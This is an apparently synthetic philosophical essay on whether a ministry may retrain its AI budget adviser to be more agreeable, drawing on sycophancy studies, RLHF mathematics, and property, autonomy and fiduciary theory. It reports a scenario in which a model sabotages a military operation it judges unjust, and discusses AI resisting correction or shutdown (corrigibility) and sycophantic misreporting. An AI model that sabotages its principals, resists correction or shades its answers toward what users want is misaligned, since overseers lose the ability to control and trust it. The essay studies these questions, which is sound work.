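# May an Owner Retrain an AI Adviser to Be More Agreeable? Property, Candor and Enforcement

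## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

An AI adviser is a language model that an organisation consults before making a decision. Its answers depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. Whoever holds the weights can change the answers by training the model further. Organisations often have good reasons to do this, such as teaching a model their terminology or correcting its mistakes. But they can also train it to agree with the people in charge, and it is far from clear that anyone is entitled to stop them.

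In an invented case, a finance ministry holds the weights of the model that advises it on the budget. For a year the model has forecast that tax receipts will fall short of the minister's plan. The minister, tired of bad news, orders the ministry's engineers to retrain the model on the minister's ratings of its answers. Nobody asks the engineers to make the model lie. By spring the forecasts are more favorable, though nothing about the receipts has changed.

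The order is fictional, but the adviser's seat has a real counterpart. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, the UAE's National Artificial Intelligence System was to join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026 and also sit on the boards of federal bodies and government companies.

In the invented case, the ministry is the owner, meaning it has both the legal right and the practical ability to change the weights. The minister is the principal, the person the adviser serves. The company that first trained the model is its developer. The minister gives the order as an officeholder, and whoever holds the office next will inherit the retrained model.

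The dispute is over whether anyone may forbid the order, on what grounds, and who could enforce the ban. People who agree on one of these questions can disagree on the next. Someone may think the order foolish and still hold that a ministry is free to damage its own tools. Someone else may think the public has every right to forbid the order, but admit that no one outside the ministry would find out if it were given. The answers may also depend on who the principal is. A shopkeeper who trains a model to praise the shop's accounts mostly harms the shop, whereas taxpayers bear the consequences of a finance minister's errors, much as customers do with a dominant firm. A dominant firm is a company whose decisions many people must accept because they have few alternatives. A candor protection is any rule, contract, institution or technical measure meant to stop a principal from removing an adviser's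 candor, and its enforcer is whoever detects a breach and imposes a remedy.

### Other ways to get better news

The minister could have left the weights alone and given the model a standing instruction to be encouraging. An auditor with access could read that instruction, and deleting it would restore the old adviser. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained two models to be warm and compared them with the original models given written instructions to be warm. The instructions also raised error rates, by as much as 12 percentage points in one model and 14 in the other when users stated a false belief. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of retraining.

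An owner can also get a more agreeable adviser by buying a different model. The purchase leaves a record, and the old model still exists somewhere. But a minister who shops around for the most flattering model gets much the same advice as one who retrains, and a rule that covers only retraining would not prevent this.

Dismissing a human adviser leaves evidence that retraining a model may not, which matters for enforcement. A sacked economist still knows her forecast and can describe it to parliament or a newspaper, and her colleagues notice that she is gone. A retrained model keeps its name and role, and unless somebody saved a copy of the earlier weights, nobody can test the earlier version. The closer human parallel is probably an official who stays in post for years and slowly learns which memos superiors appreciate.

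### Warmth and false agreement

Candor means telling the principal what the adviser's evidence supports, even when it is unwelcome. A candid adviser can still be wrong. Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the listener believes or wants, against the evidence. Agreeableness is the broader trait that an owner trains for, and it includes both sycophancy and a harmlessly warm tone.

Researchers use "sycophancy" more loosely. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it and no settled definition. None of the studies they reviewed had asked people whether they perceived the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues prefer to call the result "agreeableness bias" when people haven't been asked.

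If the minister wanted only a gentler manner, the model could warmly acknowledge the work that went into the plan and still forecast receipts 4% below it. A reply can also be cold and sycophantic, such as a curt statement that receipts are on target. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a test that scores warmth and sycophancy separately. Their running example is a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A model fails on sycophancy if it starts calling the delay deliberate because the team lead insists, or if it defers to the team lead's seniority. It also fails if it refuses to change its view when the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Ignoring the team lead's frustration lowers the model's score for warmth. By the same standard, the model should change the ministry's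 forecast in response to new figures from the tax office, but not because of the minister's rank.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives some cue about what they believe or want, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth. A reply can meet all three without saying anything false, for instance by giving the minister only the optimistic end of the forecast range. Praise is a further complication because, as *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out, a model can give either praise or agreement without the other.

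*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting agreement as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally. Otherwise the model may simply lack the information. The ministry could apply this by asking for the forecast once with the minister's opinion attached and once without. But this check can miss the damage at issue, because a model trained on one person's ratings may learn that person's standing views and give the rosy forecast to everybody, however they phrase the question. The two answers would then match. The retrained model would still be sycophantic in the sense used here, because its answers would have moved toward what the minister wants, but showing this would require comparing them with answers from the old weights.

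It is also uncertain whether an owner can make an adviser warmer without changing its other behavior. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of their study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the model's side of real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and retrained five models on the result. Wrong answers rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief. Three of the models were also retrained on the same conversations in a cold style and did about as well as before or better, which suggests that warmth caused the additional errors.

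Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They retrained models on a much larger set of similar conversations without changing the tone, and reliability still fell. One model's score on a test of common misconceptions dropped from 0.74 to 0.65 whether or not the conversations had been rewritten to be warmer. They attribute the loss to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests, and much of it disappeared when they trained on material closer to the tests. But their results still give some evidence against warmth. Even on the better-matched material, training for warmth everywhere lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs (from 0.50 to 0.27 in the worst case). Fitting the tone to the task gave higher scores than uniform warmth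 in all three. Tone can therefore be changed separately from substance, but an owner who trains for tone has to check the substance afterwards. A minister who asked only for better manners could get false agreement without intending it, so one who did intend it could claim to have asked only for manners.

### Who is able to change the weights

The ministry in the example owns the model's weights outright. It can instruct, retrain, copy or delete the model, and may hold the only copy.

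A ministry that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has nearly the same freedom within the terms of the licence. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that users can modify such models arbitrarily and run them without oversight, and that enough further training will undo any safeguard the developer built in. The developer cannot recall the copies. However, a suspicious outsider can also download the original model and compare its answers with those of the retrained one, provided the ministry has disclosed which model it started from and someone can obtain the retrained model's answers.

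When the developer instead hosts the model on its own machines and the ministry sends questions over the internet, the developer is the owner. The ministry can write instructions and choose among the models on offer, but it can retrain only if the developer sells that service, and the developer may stop selling it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives a timetable for ending its self-serve retraining. OpenAI closed the service to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new retraining jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already retrained will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

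Hosting therefore puts a second party, the developer, between the minister and the weights. The developer can refuse requests, monitor use or repair the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. By the company's account in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), that change had weakened its main check on sycophancy. The developer can also alter or retire the adviser against the ministry's wishes, and a government may reasonably dislike depending on a foreign company in this way. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that India may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer domestic models. A domestic model is subject to the state's own laws, even if the state does not hold its weights.

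### From the minister's ratings to the model's answers

The engineers in the example would probably use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training models on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when the method makes a model more sycophantic. Its formulas apply directly to the ministry if each question has two possible answers, an agreeable one (receipts are on plan) and a candid one (receipts are below plan).

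The engineers first collect ratings. They show the minister both answers to a question, the minister picks one, and they repeat this many times. Suppose the minister picks the agreeable answer in 70% of comparisons.

Next they fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the scores to the picks as follows:

probability of picking the agreeable answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

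where the gap is the agreeable answer's score minus the candid answer's. For a probability of 0.7 the gap has to be ln(0.7/0.3), which is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This number is all that survives of the minister's reasons. It would be the same if the minister had found the agreeable answers better argued, or had merely been relieved to read them.

Finally, the engineers update the policy, meaning the model's probabilities of giving each answer. They look for the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, multiplied by a weight that the engineers choose. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/weight), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

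With a penalty weight of 0.5, retraining multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.85/0.5), which is (7/3)², or about 5.4. If the original model gave the agreeable answer 25% of the time, its odds were 1 to 3. Retraining raises them to about 1.8 to 1, so the model now gives the agreeable answer about 64% of the time.

The result is sensitive to both the minister's taste and the engineers' setting. Each row below starts from the same 25%.

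| Minister picks the agreeable answer | Penalty weight | Agreeable replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 44% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 64% |
| 70% | 0.25 | 91% |
| 55% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 6% |

With the weight at 0.25 the model agrees with the minister far more often than the minister preferred agreement in the first place. A technician picks that weight, quite possibly without the minister ever hearing of it. In OpenAI's hosted version of preference training, a variant that skips the separate reward model, it is one of the settings for a job, which OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists as "beta". (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse, so a weight of 0.5 is a β of 2 in their notation.)

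The last row also matters because the same procedure would have made the model more candid if the minister had rewarded correction. Shapira and colleagues found both effects in practice. They took questions in which the user suggests or presses a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting harder for high scores made replies to those questions more sycophantic and replies to the rest less so.

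The ministry is likely to do worse than that, because the same person asks the questions and rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent raters would, since people favour answers that match what they already believe. If they are right, even a minister who is not vain, but sincerely believes the plan is sound and so marks gloomy forecasts as mistakes, would make the model more sycophantic.

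The effect of the training also depends on how often the original model gave the agreeable answer. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the training in the worked example would have raised the rate to about 5%. Training is therefore fairly unlikely to change the answer to a question that the original model almost always answered the same way, but budget forecasts are seldom questions of that kind.

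The 64% figure is calculated for an idealised case and is not a prediction. The formulas assume unlimited ratings and perfect training, but a busy minister might supply only a few hundred ratings. Real models also choose among a vast number of possible replies, and under strong training a few agreeable replies with extremely high scores can push the model toward agreement even when candid replies score higher on average.

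Shapira and colleagues use the same mathematics to show that subtracting a suitable amount from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief keeps training from increasing sycophancy, while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the ministry's case the amount is ln(7/3), exactly the gap that the minister's ratings created, and subtracting it brings the agreeable answer back to 25%. The engineers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and they would need to know which of the minister's beliefs are false. They would also need the minister's permission to apply the correction.

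## Philosophical arguments for the owner's right to retrain

The simplest defence of the minister's order is that the ministry owns the model. Better defences appeal to personal freedom, elections, safety and the dangers of policing the truth. Philosophers developed most of these arguments about houses, letters and human conduct, so a defender of retraining has to adapt them, and some apply to AI advisers better than others.

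### Deleting and altering

The property argument runs as follows:

1. The ministry owns the model.
2. An owner may use, manage, alter and even destroy what it owns.
3. Retraining is a way of altering a model, and a milder act than deleting it.
4. So the ministry may retrain the model, whatever it trains for.

The list of an owner's powers goes back to the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, whose essay *Ownership* (1961) divided ownership into eleven parts, or "incidents". They include the right to use a thing, the right to manage it (to decide who uses it and how) and the right to its capital (to sell, consume, waste or destroy it). Honoré did not list the right to alter a thing separately. *The Fragmentation of Ownership* (Gaus, 2012) restates the scheme and groups modifying a thing with wasting and destroying it.

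The argument that a right to destroy includes a right to alter is also old. *The Right To Destroy* (Strahilevitz, 2005) describes a few early American courts that regarded destruction as the most extreme use of property and reasoned that anyone who may destroy a thing may also do less to it. One Louisiana judge argued in 1880 that if owners may destroy their property, it is hard to see why they may not leave it intact and choose who gets it when they die. By the same logic, a ministry that may delete its model may retrain it instead.

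But altering a thing is not always a lesser act than destroying it. Strahilevitz gives a qualified defence of the right to destroy, but he separates it from a right to abuse, which he thinks there are good reasons to limit. Burning a confidential letter destroys it without abusing it, and whipping a donkey does the reverse. The donkey example depends on the animal's suffering, but a similar problem arises with instruments that other people trust. A grocer may throw away the shop's scales but may not tamper with them and go on selling fruit by weight. Likewise, a ministry that deletes its forecasting model knows it has no forecast, but if it retrains the model to be more agreeable, parliament and the state's lenders may go on believing the forecasts.

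A defender of the property argument can reply that the grocer's offence is cheating customers, and that a grocer who tampers with the kitchen scales at home wrongs nobody. That seems right. The argument works when only the owner relies on the model, and gets weaker as other people rely on it too.

Retraining may not be milder than destruction. Strahilevitz defines destruction as eliminating the value of all future interests in a durable thing. By this definition, a ministry that retrains a copy and archives the original has destroyed nothing, but one that overwrites its only copy has destroyed the candid adviser and installed a different one under the same name.

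Property rights have also always had limits. Honoré's list includes a duty not to use a thing harmfully, and *The Government's Right to Destroy* (2015) names arson laws, zoning and historic preservation among the obstacles to demolishing one's own building. These limits don't show that retraining an adviser to be more agreeable should be limited too, and a defender of the owner's right may fairly ask for a reason. But owners owe reasons too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised January 2026) describes private property as continually in need of public justification, because owners can make decisions without regard to other people's needs and public force then upholds those decisions.

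The same entry's distinction between private and collective property is a bigger difficulty for the ministry. A private owner does not act as society's agent. In the entry's example, a woman who owns a steel factory may close it in her own interest, even if the town suffers badly. Military bases, by contrast, are collective property, and the community decides how to use them according to the social interest. A finance ministry's model is much more like the base than the factory. The minister controls it only as an official, and so never had a private owner's freedom to do as she likes.

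### Choosing whom to listen to

A private person can appeal to a better argument than ownership, which is that people may run their own lives, even badly. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society should leave people alone when their conduct affects only themselves, or only other adults who accept the effects. Others may advise a person, even against his wishes, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill thought that the mistakes a person makes against advice do far less harm than letting others force him to do what they think is good for him.

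Suppose a retired teacher keeps a model on her home computer and retrains it to praise her novel. On Mill's view, her friends may tell her that this is a bad idea, but they have no right to stop her.

Jeremy Waldron extended the protection from foolish acts to wrong ones in his article "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). One of his examples is a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity. Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Rights protect whole ranges of choice because having those choices lets people shape their own lives, and any such range will include some wrong options. So people sometimes have a right to do wrong, meaning that others may criticise them but may not interfere. Muñoz summarises the point in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of Mark Osiel's book of that name, by saying that rights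 would not truly protect autonomy if they covered only bland choices, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Course notes from Pomona College separate the modest claim that there can be a right to do wrong, which is all the teacher needs, from Waldron's bolder claim that there must be one.

The freedom to choose one's own counsel would protect the owner's decision to retrain. This freedom covers which friends to confide in, which newspapers to read, and which doctor or priest to consult. People have long used it to surround themselves with flatterers, and few would want an official to approve their friends. Retraining a model to be more agreeable looks like a new way of using the same freedom.

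But Wright asks why, if rights exist to serve autonomy, we shouldn't check whether a particular choice serves it and step in when it doesn't. The teacher arguably makes herself less able to run her own life, since she loses a source of correction. Wright finds no explicit answer in Waldron and supplies one. Outsiders are fallible and biased, so when they intervene case by case, they are as likely to frustrate someone's autonomy as to promote it. Protecting broad kinds of choice serves autonomy better overall, even though it protects some bad choices. This seems enough to protect the teacher. But Wright's version covers only people who don't know they are doing wrong, so it would not protect someone who retrains a model to mislead a business partner.

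Criticism can also restrain people when the law doesn't. According to Muñoz, Osiel's book argues that stigma often keeps people from abusing their rights, which allows the law to leave those rights broad. Stigma can't deter owners from retraining that nobody hears about, so there may be a case for disclosure even where a ban would be wrong.

The autonomy argument gives the minister much weaker support. Mill would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. The policeman has made himself unfit for a duty he owes the public, and Mill thinks liberty no longer protects conduct that creates a definite risk of damage. A minister who trains the budget adviser to agree has similarly impaired the ministry's judgment.

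Mill's treatment of debtors fits a small firm better. If a man cannot pay his creditors because he lived extravagantly, Mill would allow punishment for failing the creditors, but not for the extravagance. Similarly, a shop that goes bankrupt after a year of flattering sales forecasts has wronged the suppliers it cannot pay, who can pursue the debt without a special rule about how the shop trained its model.

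A minister might instead claim a right that belongs to the office. Waldron's later work describes "responsibility-rights", which attach to roles such as parent, doctor or soldier. People in these roles get discretion because they have an important job and a responsibility to do it well. A minister needs some discretion over official advice, for instance to drop an adviser who is always late or impossible to understand. It is harder to see how making the advice worthless could be part of the job. Osiel objects that roles vary by time and place, so philosophers cannot simply deduce what a given role demands. In a country where ministers openly appoint loyalists, a minister might say that the role has always allowed for agreeable counsel. But everyone there knows that the appointees are loyalists, whereas the ministry presents its budget forecast as an estimate.

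### Who answers to voters

The minister has one argument that the teacher lacks, which is democratic accountability. Voters can remove the government, but they cannot remove the developer that gave the model its character or an auditor who forbids changes to it. If an adviser's character influences decisions that bind the public, the argument goes, the public should be able to dismiss whoever controls that character.

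MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, give some reason to take this seriously. They expect AI systems to advise political leaders and chief executives, and they compare the companies that train these systems to someone hiring humanity's whole future workforce. They write that if a model encodes a single company's values, its government may reasonably see the company as a threat to national security. In one of their scenarios, a model with an exemplary character reasonably believes that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. Nobody elected the company whose training led to the sabotage, even if the operation was unjust.

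Candor is very different from sabotage, however, because the minister can still ignore an adviser that forecasts a shortfall. The newsletter version of the essay, Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, includes a milder scenario in which a head of state wants to seize part of an allied country and asks her AI chief of staff for a plan. A sycophantic model praises the idea and starts work on it, while a more candid one tells her that it sees major problems and asks her to think them through. She can still overrule the candid model, so a candor protection would take away only her power to decide in advance what she will hear.

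Overruling the adviser instead of retraining it would also preserve a record, which accountability requires. A minister who overrules a candid forecast leaves evidence that the adviser predicted the shortfall. After retraining, the files show an adviser that agreed, and the minister can blame bad luck or the model. The argument from accountability therefore supports a right to overrule advice much better than a right to remove it. A defender might reply that voters judge results and will notice when the money runs out, and sometimes they will. But a shortfall can emerge after the election and have several causes, and the old forecast may be the best evidence that the government could have foreseen it.

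A candor protection also doesn't have to come from the developer. A parliament could forbid ministries to train official advisers on ministers' approval, and a later parliament could repeal the rule, so elected people would remain in charge. The minister can therefore reasonably object when a company, especially a foreign one, fixes the adviser's character on its own authority, but has a weak case against a statute. Governments that don't face competitive elections can't make the minister's argument. Neither can dominant firms, because nobody elects their executives and their customers can't easily punish them by leaving.

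### Keeping a faulty model repairable

Even a government that wanted a candid adviser would need to be able to retrain it. Training can produce unintended faults, and some appear only in use. Instructions can hide some faults, but the owner may have to change the weights to remove them. If nobody may do that, the owner must either live with the faults or discard the model.

AI safety researchers use the word corrigibility for a model's acceptance of correction, retraining and shutdown by those entitled to order them. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained in *Corrigibility* (2015) why designers can't take it for granted. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, because it would then do less to achieve the original one. They wanted a system that would tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off and would not deceive or manipulate its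 programmers. It should also keep safety measures such as a shutdown button working, and build the same properties into any new system it created.

They examined several designs and found none that met all of these requirements. One design gives the system exactly as much expected value if someone presses the off button as it would have had otherwise. The system then has no reason to prevent the press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

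This work supports a strong objection to protecting candor by making a model resist retraining, because a model with mistaken views could resist as firmly as one with correct views. The objection is much weaker against rules that bind the owner. If the law required two officials to approve any change to the adviser's weights, the minister would lose some freedom, but the model would still accept every change the officials ordered. Retraining also does not always correct a model, since engineers can use it to insert a fault as well as to remove one.

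Training for agreement can also make later repairs harder. An adviser that has learned to reassure the minister about tax receipts may be just as reassuring when asked about its own mistakes. MacAskill and Davidson suggest aiming for AI systems with several independent safety traits, including honesty and deference to humans, so that a failure in one need not be catastrophic. Training for sycophancy gives up honesty to get more deference. A careful owner could still find the faults by testing the model against outside data, but a minister who ordered the retraining to stop bad news is unlikely to order those tests.

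### Who would judge what is true

Suppose parliament forbids anyone to train the budget adviser away from the evidence. An enforcer must then decide what the evidence supports. It can be wrong, and on political questions it may also have interests of its own. If the same enforcer supervises every ministry, its errors will spread to all of their advisers, whereas a vain minister who retrains an adviser affects only that one. A defender of retraining can conclude that the ban would do more harm than the retraining it prevents.

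Mill had a similar worry about the press. In a passage reprinted in the University of Wisconsin's *Mill On Freedom*, he argues that a legislature or executive whose interests differ from the people's should not determine "what doctrines or what arguments they shall be allowed to hear". But here the worry applies to the minister as well as the enforcer. If the public reads the ministry's forecasts, a minister who retrains the forecaster is also deciding what the public hears.

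A ban on all retraining would save the enforcer from having to judge which changes are acceptable, but it would also block valuable ones. Developers have what MacAskill and Davidson call "major latitude" over a model's character, so a ban would preserve a developer's errors and biases along with everything else. Some owners have retrained models to remove censorship, which a ban would have prevented. A ban would even stop a minister from making the model more candid by rewarding it for corrections.

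A narrower rule could regulate how the ministry trains the model without regulating its forecasts. It would allow training on actual tax receipts but not on the minister's approval. Without having to predict next year's receipts, the enforcer would check what the engineers rewarded and could also request forecasts made with and without the minister's opinion.

Both checks can fail. Engineers can disguise the minister's approval by recording it as "quality ratings". Asking twice won't catch a model that has absorbed the minister's standing views. Comparing the model with its old weights would reveal the change, but not which forecast was right.

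Still, fallible enforcers can reasonably judge some matters. Wright considers a version of this argument, on which nobody may stop a wrong act without knowing that it is wrong, and finds it less promising than it looks, because people can be fairly confident that they have some knowledge of right and wrong. They can also be confident about some facts. If the model reports that receipts are on target while the tax office's figures show that they are not, an enforcer can easily recognize the error. Forecasts can eventually be checked against the money that comes in. Advice about whether a tax is fair or a war is just can't be tested this way, so the fallible-judge objection keeps most of its force on such questions.

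### Binding oneself in advance

In all of these arguments, the owner wants to retrain the adviser and somebody else wants to prevent it. But the minister may want each of these at different times. Suppose that on taking office, the minister told the engineers never to train the adviser on ministerial ratings, knowing that bad news becomes tiresome. A year later, the minister wants the order lifted. Which instruction should the engineers follow?

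Jon Elster, a social theorist, studied such cases in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. For Elster, people bind themselves when they act now to make it more likely that they will carry out a later decision. The act has to start a process in the outside world, so merely resolving to be strong doesn't count. By that standard, the minister's first order was hardly binding, because a minister who controls the weights and commands the engineers can withdraw it whenever it becomes inconvenient. To be bound, the minister would have to give someone else a veto or custody of the weights.

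If the minister had done that, respect for autonomy would no longer point clearly toward letting the owner retrain. It might even favour holding the minister to the earlier choice. But the minister may know more later. For example, a year of receipts above forecast might show that the model is too pessimistic. A sensible arrangement would therefore leave a way out, such as a waiting period or an outside reviewer's consent. A waiting period would give the minister's irritation time to pass, and any fault in the model would still be there to correct afterwards.

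The idea of self-binding also fits a person better than an office. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster backed away from treating constitutions as acts of self-binding, since the people who write them often aim to bind others. A minister who locks the adviser's weights also binds the next minister, who never agreed to the lock and may have won office by attacking the old forecasts. A lasting rule for a state therefore can't rest on one minister's consent and must be justified by what the public is owed.

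### What each kind of owner can claim

The retired teacher keeps nearly all of her right to retrain her model. She may train it to agree with her for the same reason she may choose flattering friends, provided she does not pass its answers off to other people as honest advice. Mill allows others to press unwelcome advice on her, so a company that sells retraining could reasonably be required to warn her how it may affect the model's accuracy. If she has asked someone to hold her to keeping the model candid, that person does not override her autonomy by doing so.

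A shopkeeper who owns the whole business and wants some encouragement is in almost the same position. Partners, employees and lenders may lose money if they trust the model's figures, but they can usually ask for proper accounts, hold the shopkeeper to existing duties or leave, so a special rule about retraining seems unnecessary. These safeguards weaken as a firm grows and people lose the option of leaving, so the shopkeeper's argument doesn't automatically apply to a dominant firm.

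Among owners, a state has the weakest claim to an adviser that pleases its leaders, because it holds the model on the public's behalf and its ministers are on duty when they consult it. It has a strong claim to repair or replace the model, overrule its advice, and reject a character a developer has imposed. It can do all of this without training the model on a minister's approval. If a rule forbade only that training, the minister's best remaining argument against it would be that nobody can be trusted to enforce it.

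## Philosophical arguments for protecting candor in the public interest

A minister may be free to have an agreeable adviser even with a weak claim to one, because governments do many unwise things that no rule forbids. Anyone who wants to restrict the retraining has to show whom it wrongs. The main candidates are the people who suffer from bad decisions, the public on whose behalf officials hold power, and those who can't escape the decision-maker. Another concern is about leaders whose staff never object.

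### Who pays for the mistake

If the ministry overestimates tax receipts, it will have to borrow more, raise taxes or cut spending halfway through the year. A patient whose hospital ward closes because of those cuts had no part in choosing the budget adviser and has probably never heard of it. Mill's defence of foolish choices doesn't apply here, because it covers only harm to the chooser and to adults who accept that harm.

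This argument seems to rule out too much. A minister who hears a candid forecast and ignores it does the patient the same harm, and few people would forbid ministers to ignore advice. But retraining is especially tempting, because the minister can gain from it personally while other people suffer nearly all of the harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that candid advice to a leader would avoid an expected public loss of 200 million. This already allows for the chance that the leader ignores the advice, so if the leader heeded only one warning in five, the loss at stake would be a billion. The leader personally bears 1% of the loss. Suppose also that we value the embarrassment and lost support the leader suffers from hearing unwelcome advice at 5 million. A sole trader faces the same advice and the same discomfort, but bears the whole loss.

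| | Leader | Sole trader |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of the loss that candor would avoid | 2 million | 200 million |
| Discomfort that retraining removes | 5 million | 5 million |
| Own result from retraining | gains 3 million | loses 195 million |
| Loss to everyone else | 198 million | none |

The leader does better by retraining the adviser, although this leaves the public as a whole 195 million worse off. The trader might retrain out of vanity, but she would bear the loss herself.

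With these numbers, a decision-maker gains from retraining if their share of the loss is below 2.5% (5 million divided by 200 million). One remedy is to raise that share. A company can pay its chief executive in stock that falls after a bad decision, but no minister could pay 2.5% of a loss this size. Another remedy is to make candor less unpleasant. If the adviser delivered bad news tactfully and in private, so that it cost the leader 1 million instead of 5 million, the leader would have a selfish reason to keep the adviser candid. But privacy would also hide the warning from voters and make it easier to ignore.

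The illustration leaves out the cost of enforcing a rule. It also assumes that candid advice is better on average than agreeable advice, which may not be true when the adviser has poor information.

### Office as a trust

The harm argument treats the minister like a factory owner whose smoke drifts over the neighbours. An older tradition holds that officials never have power for their own use. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that people give rulers power for a purpose, and that rulers who plainly neglect that purpose forfeit the power.

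One of his examples resembles the case of the retrained adviser. He wrote that an executive breaches its trust if it uses public money and offices to fill the legislature with people who have promised how they will vote. Citizens choose representatives to "freely act and advise" after examining a question, and people who "give their Votes before they hear the Debate" can't do that. Training a model on the minister's ratings similarly fixes part of its answer before the year's receipts come in.

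The parallel isn't exact, since nobody elects the budget model and ministers usually choose their own staff. But Locke also thought flattery was one reason people needed laws to limit their rulers. In his account, early kings governed largely at their own discretion. The people set explicit limits after weak kings, misled by their own mistakes or by flatterers, used that discretion for private ends.

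Locke gives a reason to limit the minister but no practical way to do it, because his remedy is far too drastic a response to retraining a forecaster. When rulers and people disagree about whether the rulers have broken their trust, he finds "no Judge on Earth" and leaves the people to "appeal to Heaven", which in practice meant resistance. He expected people to put up with great mistakes before going that far.

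Modern lawyers have looked to the law of fiduciaries. A fiduciary holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee does for a child who has inherited money. Criddle and Fox-Decent apply this idea to states in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016). They hold that every state action must be interpretable as taken on behalf of everyone subject to the state's power. They also hold that a fiduciary's duty of care is a process that includes clarifying the problem, identifying the permissible options, weighing each one and having an objectively reasonable case for the choice. A minister who has trained the adviser to favor the plan can go through all these steps without learning whether the plan is sound.

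Criddle and Fox-Decent also discuss a stricter rule, which forbids fiduciaries from entering into self-interested transactions without the beneficiary's consent, even in good faith. Under a similar rule for retraining, the enforcer would not have to show that the minister meant to deceive anyone. Applying the rule to retraining would stretch it, however, because peace of mind is not a transaction.

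Lawyers disagree about how much fiduciaries owe. Leib and Galoob, in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), think fiduciaries must act for the right reasons, and must seek out and respond to new information about their beneficiaries' interests. Training an adviser to stop supplying such information would flagrantly breach that duty. But Leib and Galoob also consider it an open question whether a fiduciary theory of administration is viable. Criddle and Fox-Decent think the theory fits administration but deny that the law examines a fiduciary's motives.

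Galoob and Leib imagined hedge fund managers who let a program make their investment decisions. They consider these managers disloyal, even though the managers take no secret profits and have no conflicts of interest. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that they know of no real case like this, although trading by algorithm is common. The managers merely delegated, but the minister did something worse by ordering engineers to tilt the advice toward the plan. That order looks careless even by Criddle and Fox-Decent's more modest standard.

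A trustee usually has a few beneficiaries, whereas a finance minister has millions. *Fiduciary Government*, by Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, lists candor among the duties that scholars ascribe to officials, but it also describes difficulties in treating officials as fiduciaries. A legislator might owe loyalty to the people who voted for her, to all citizens, or to future generations as well, and she can't act in the best interests of each. It is also unclear whether she should follow her principal's current wishes, as an agent would, or use her own judgment, as a trustee would. The book also reports the legal scholar Seth Davis's objections that a thin version of the fiduciary theory merely restates old puzzles and that a demanding one constrains officials too much.

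These problems are less serious for forecasts than for budgets. Citizens who disagree about whether to build a railway mostly share an interest in knowing whether the money exists. A contractor who hopes to build it may prefer an optimistic forecast, but the ministry hardly owes the contractor one. As *Fiduciary Principles and the State* (2019) points out, people can learn from fiduciary law without accepting a complete theory of political legitimacy.

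### Whose model is it?

Trust law divides ownership between a trustee, who holds legal title and can sell or alter the property, and a beneficiary, who is entitled to its benefit. A trustee may have the power to sell the trust's house, but may not sell it to her brother below its value. If the ministry holds its model in a similar way, it can have full legal power to change the weights and still wrong the public by changing them for the minister's comfort. In that case, the minister is only an agent of the public, the model's real owner. Telling the two sides to let the legitimate owner decide would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about who that is.

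Yet the public can act only through institutions. Suppose parliament openly allowed ministers to train official AI advisers on the ministers' own ratings. Someone who sees officials as the public's agents could say that the public, as owner, had consented, while someone who sees them as trustees could answer, with Locke, that the legislature also holds its power on trust. Either way, open permission would remove part of the complaint, because people would know how much to trust the forecasts.

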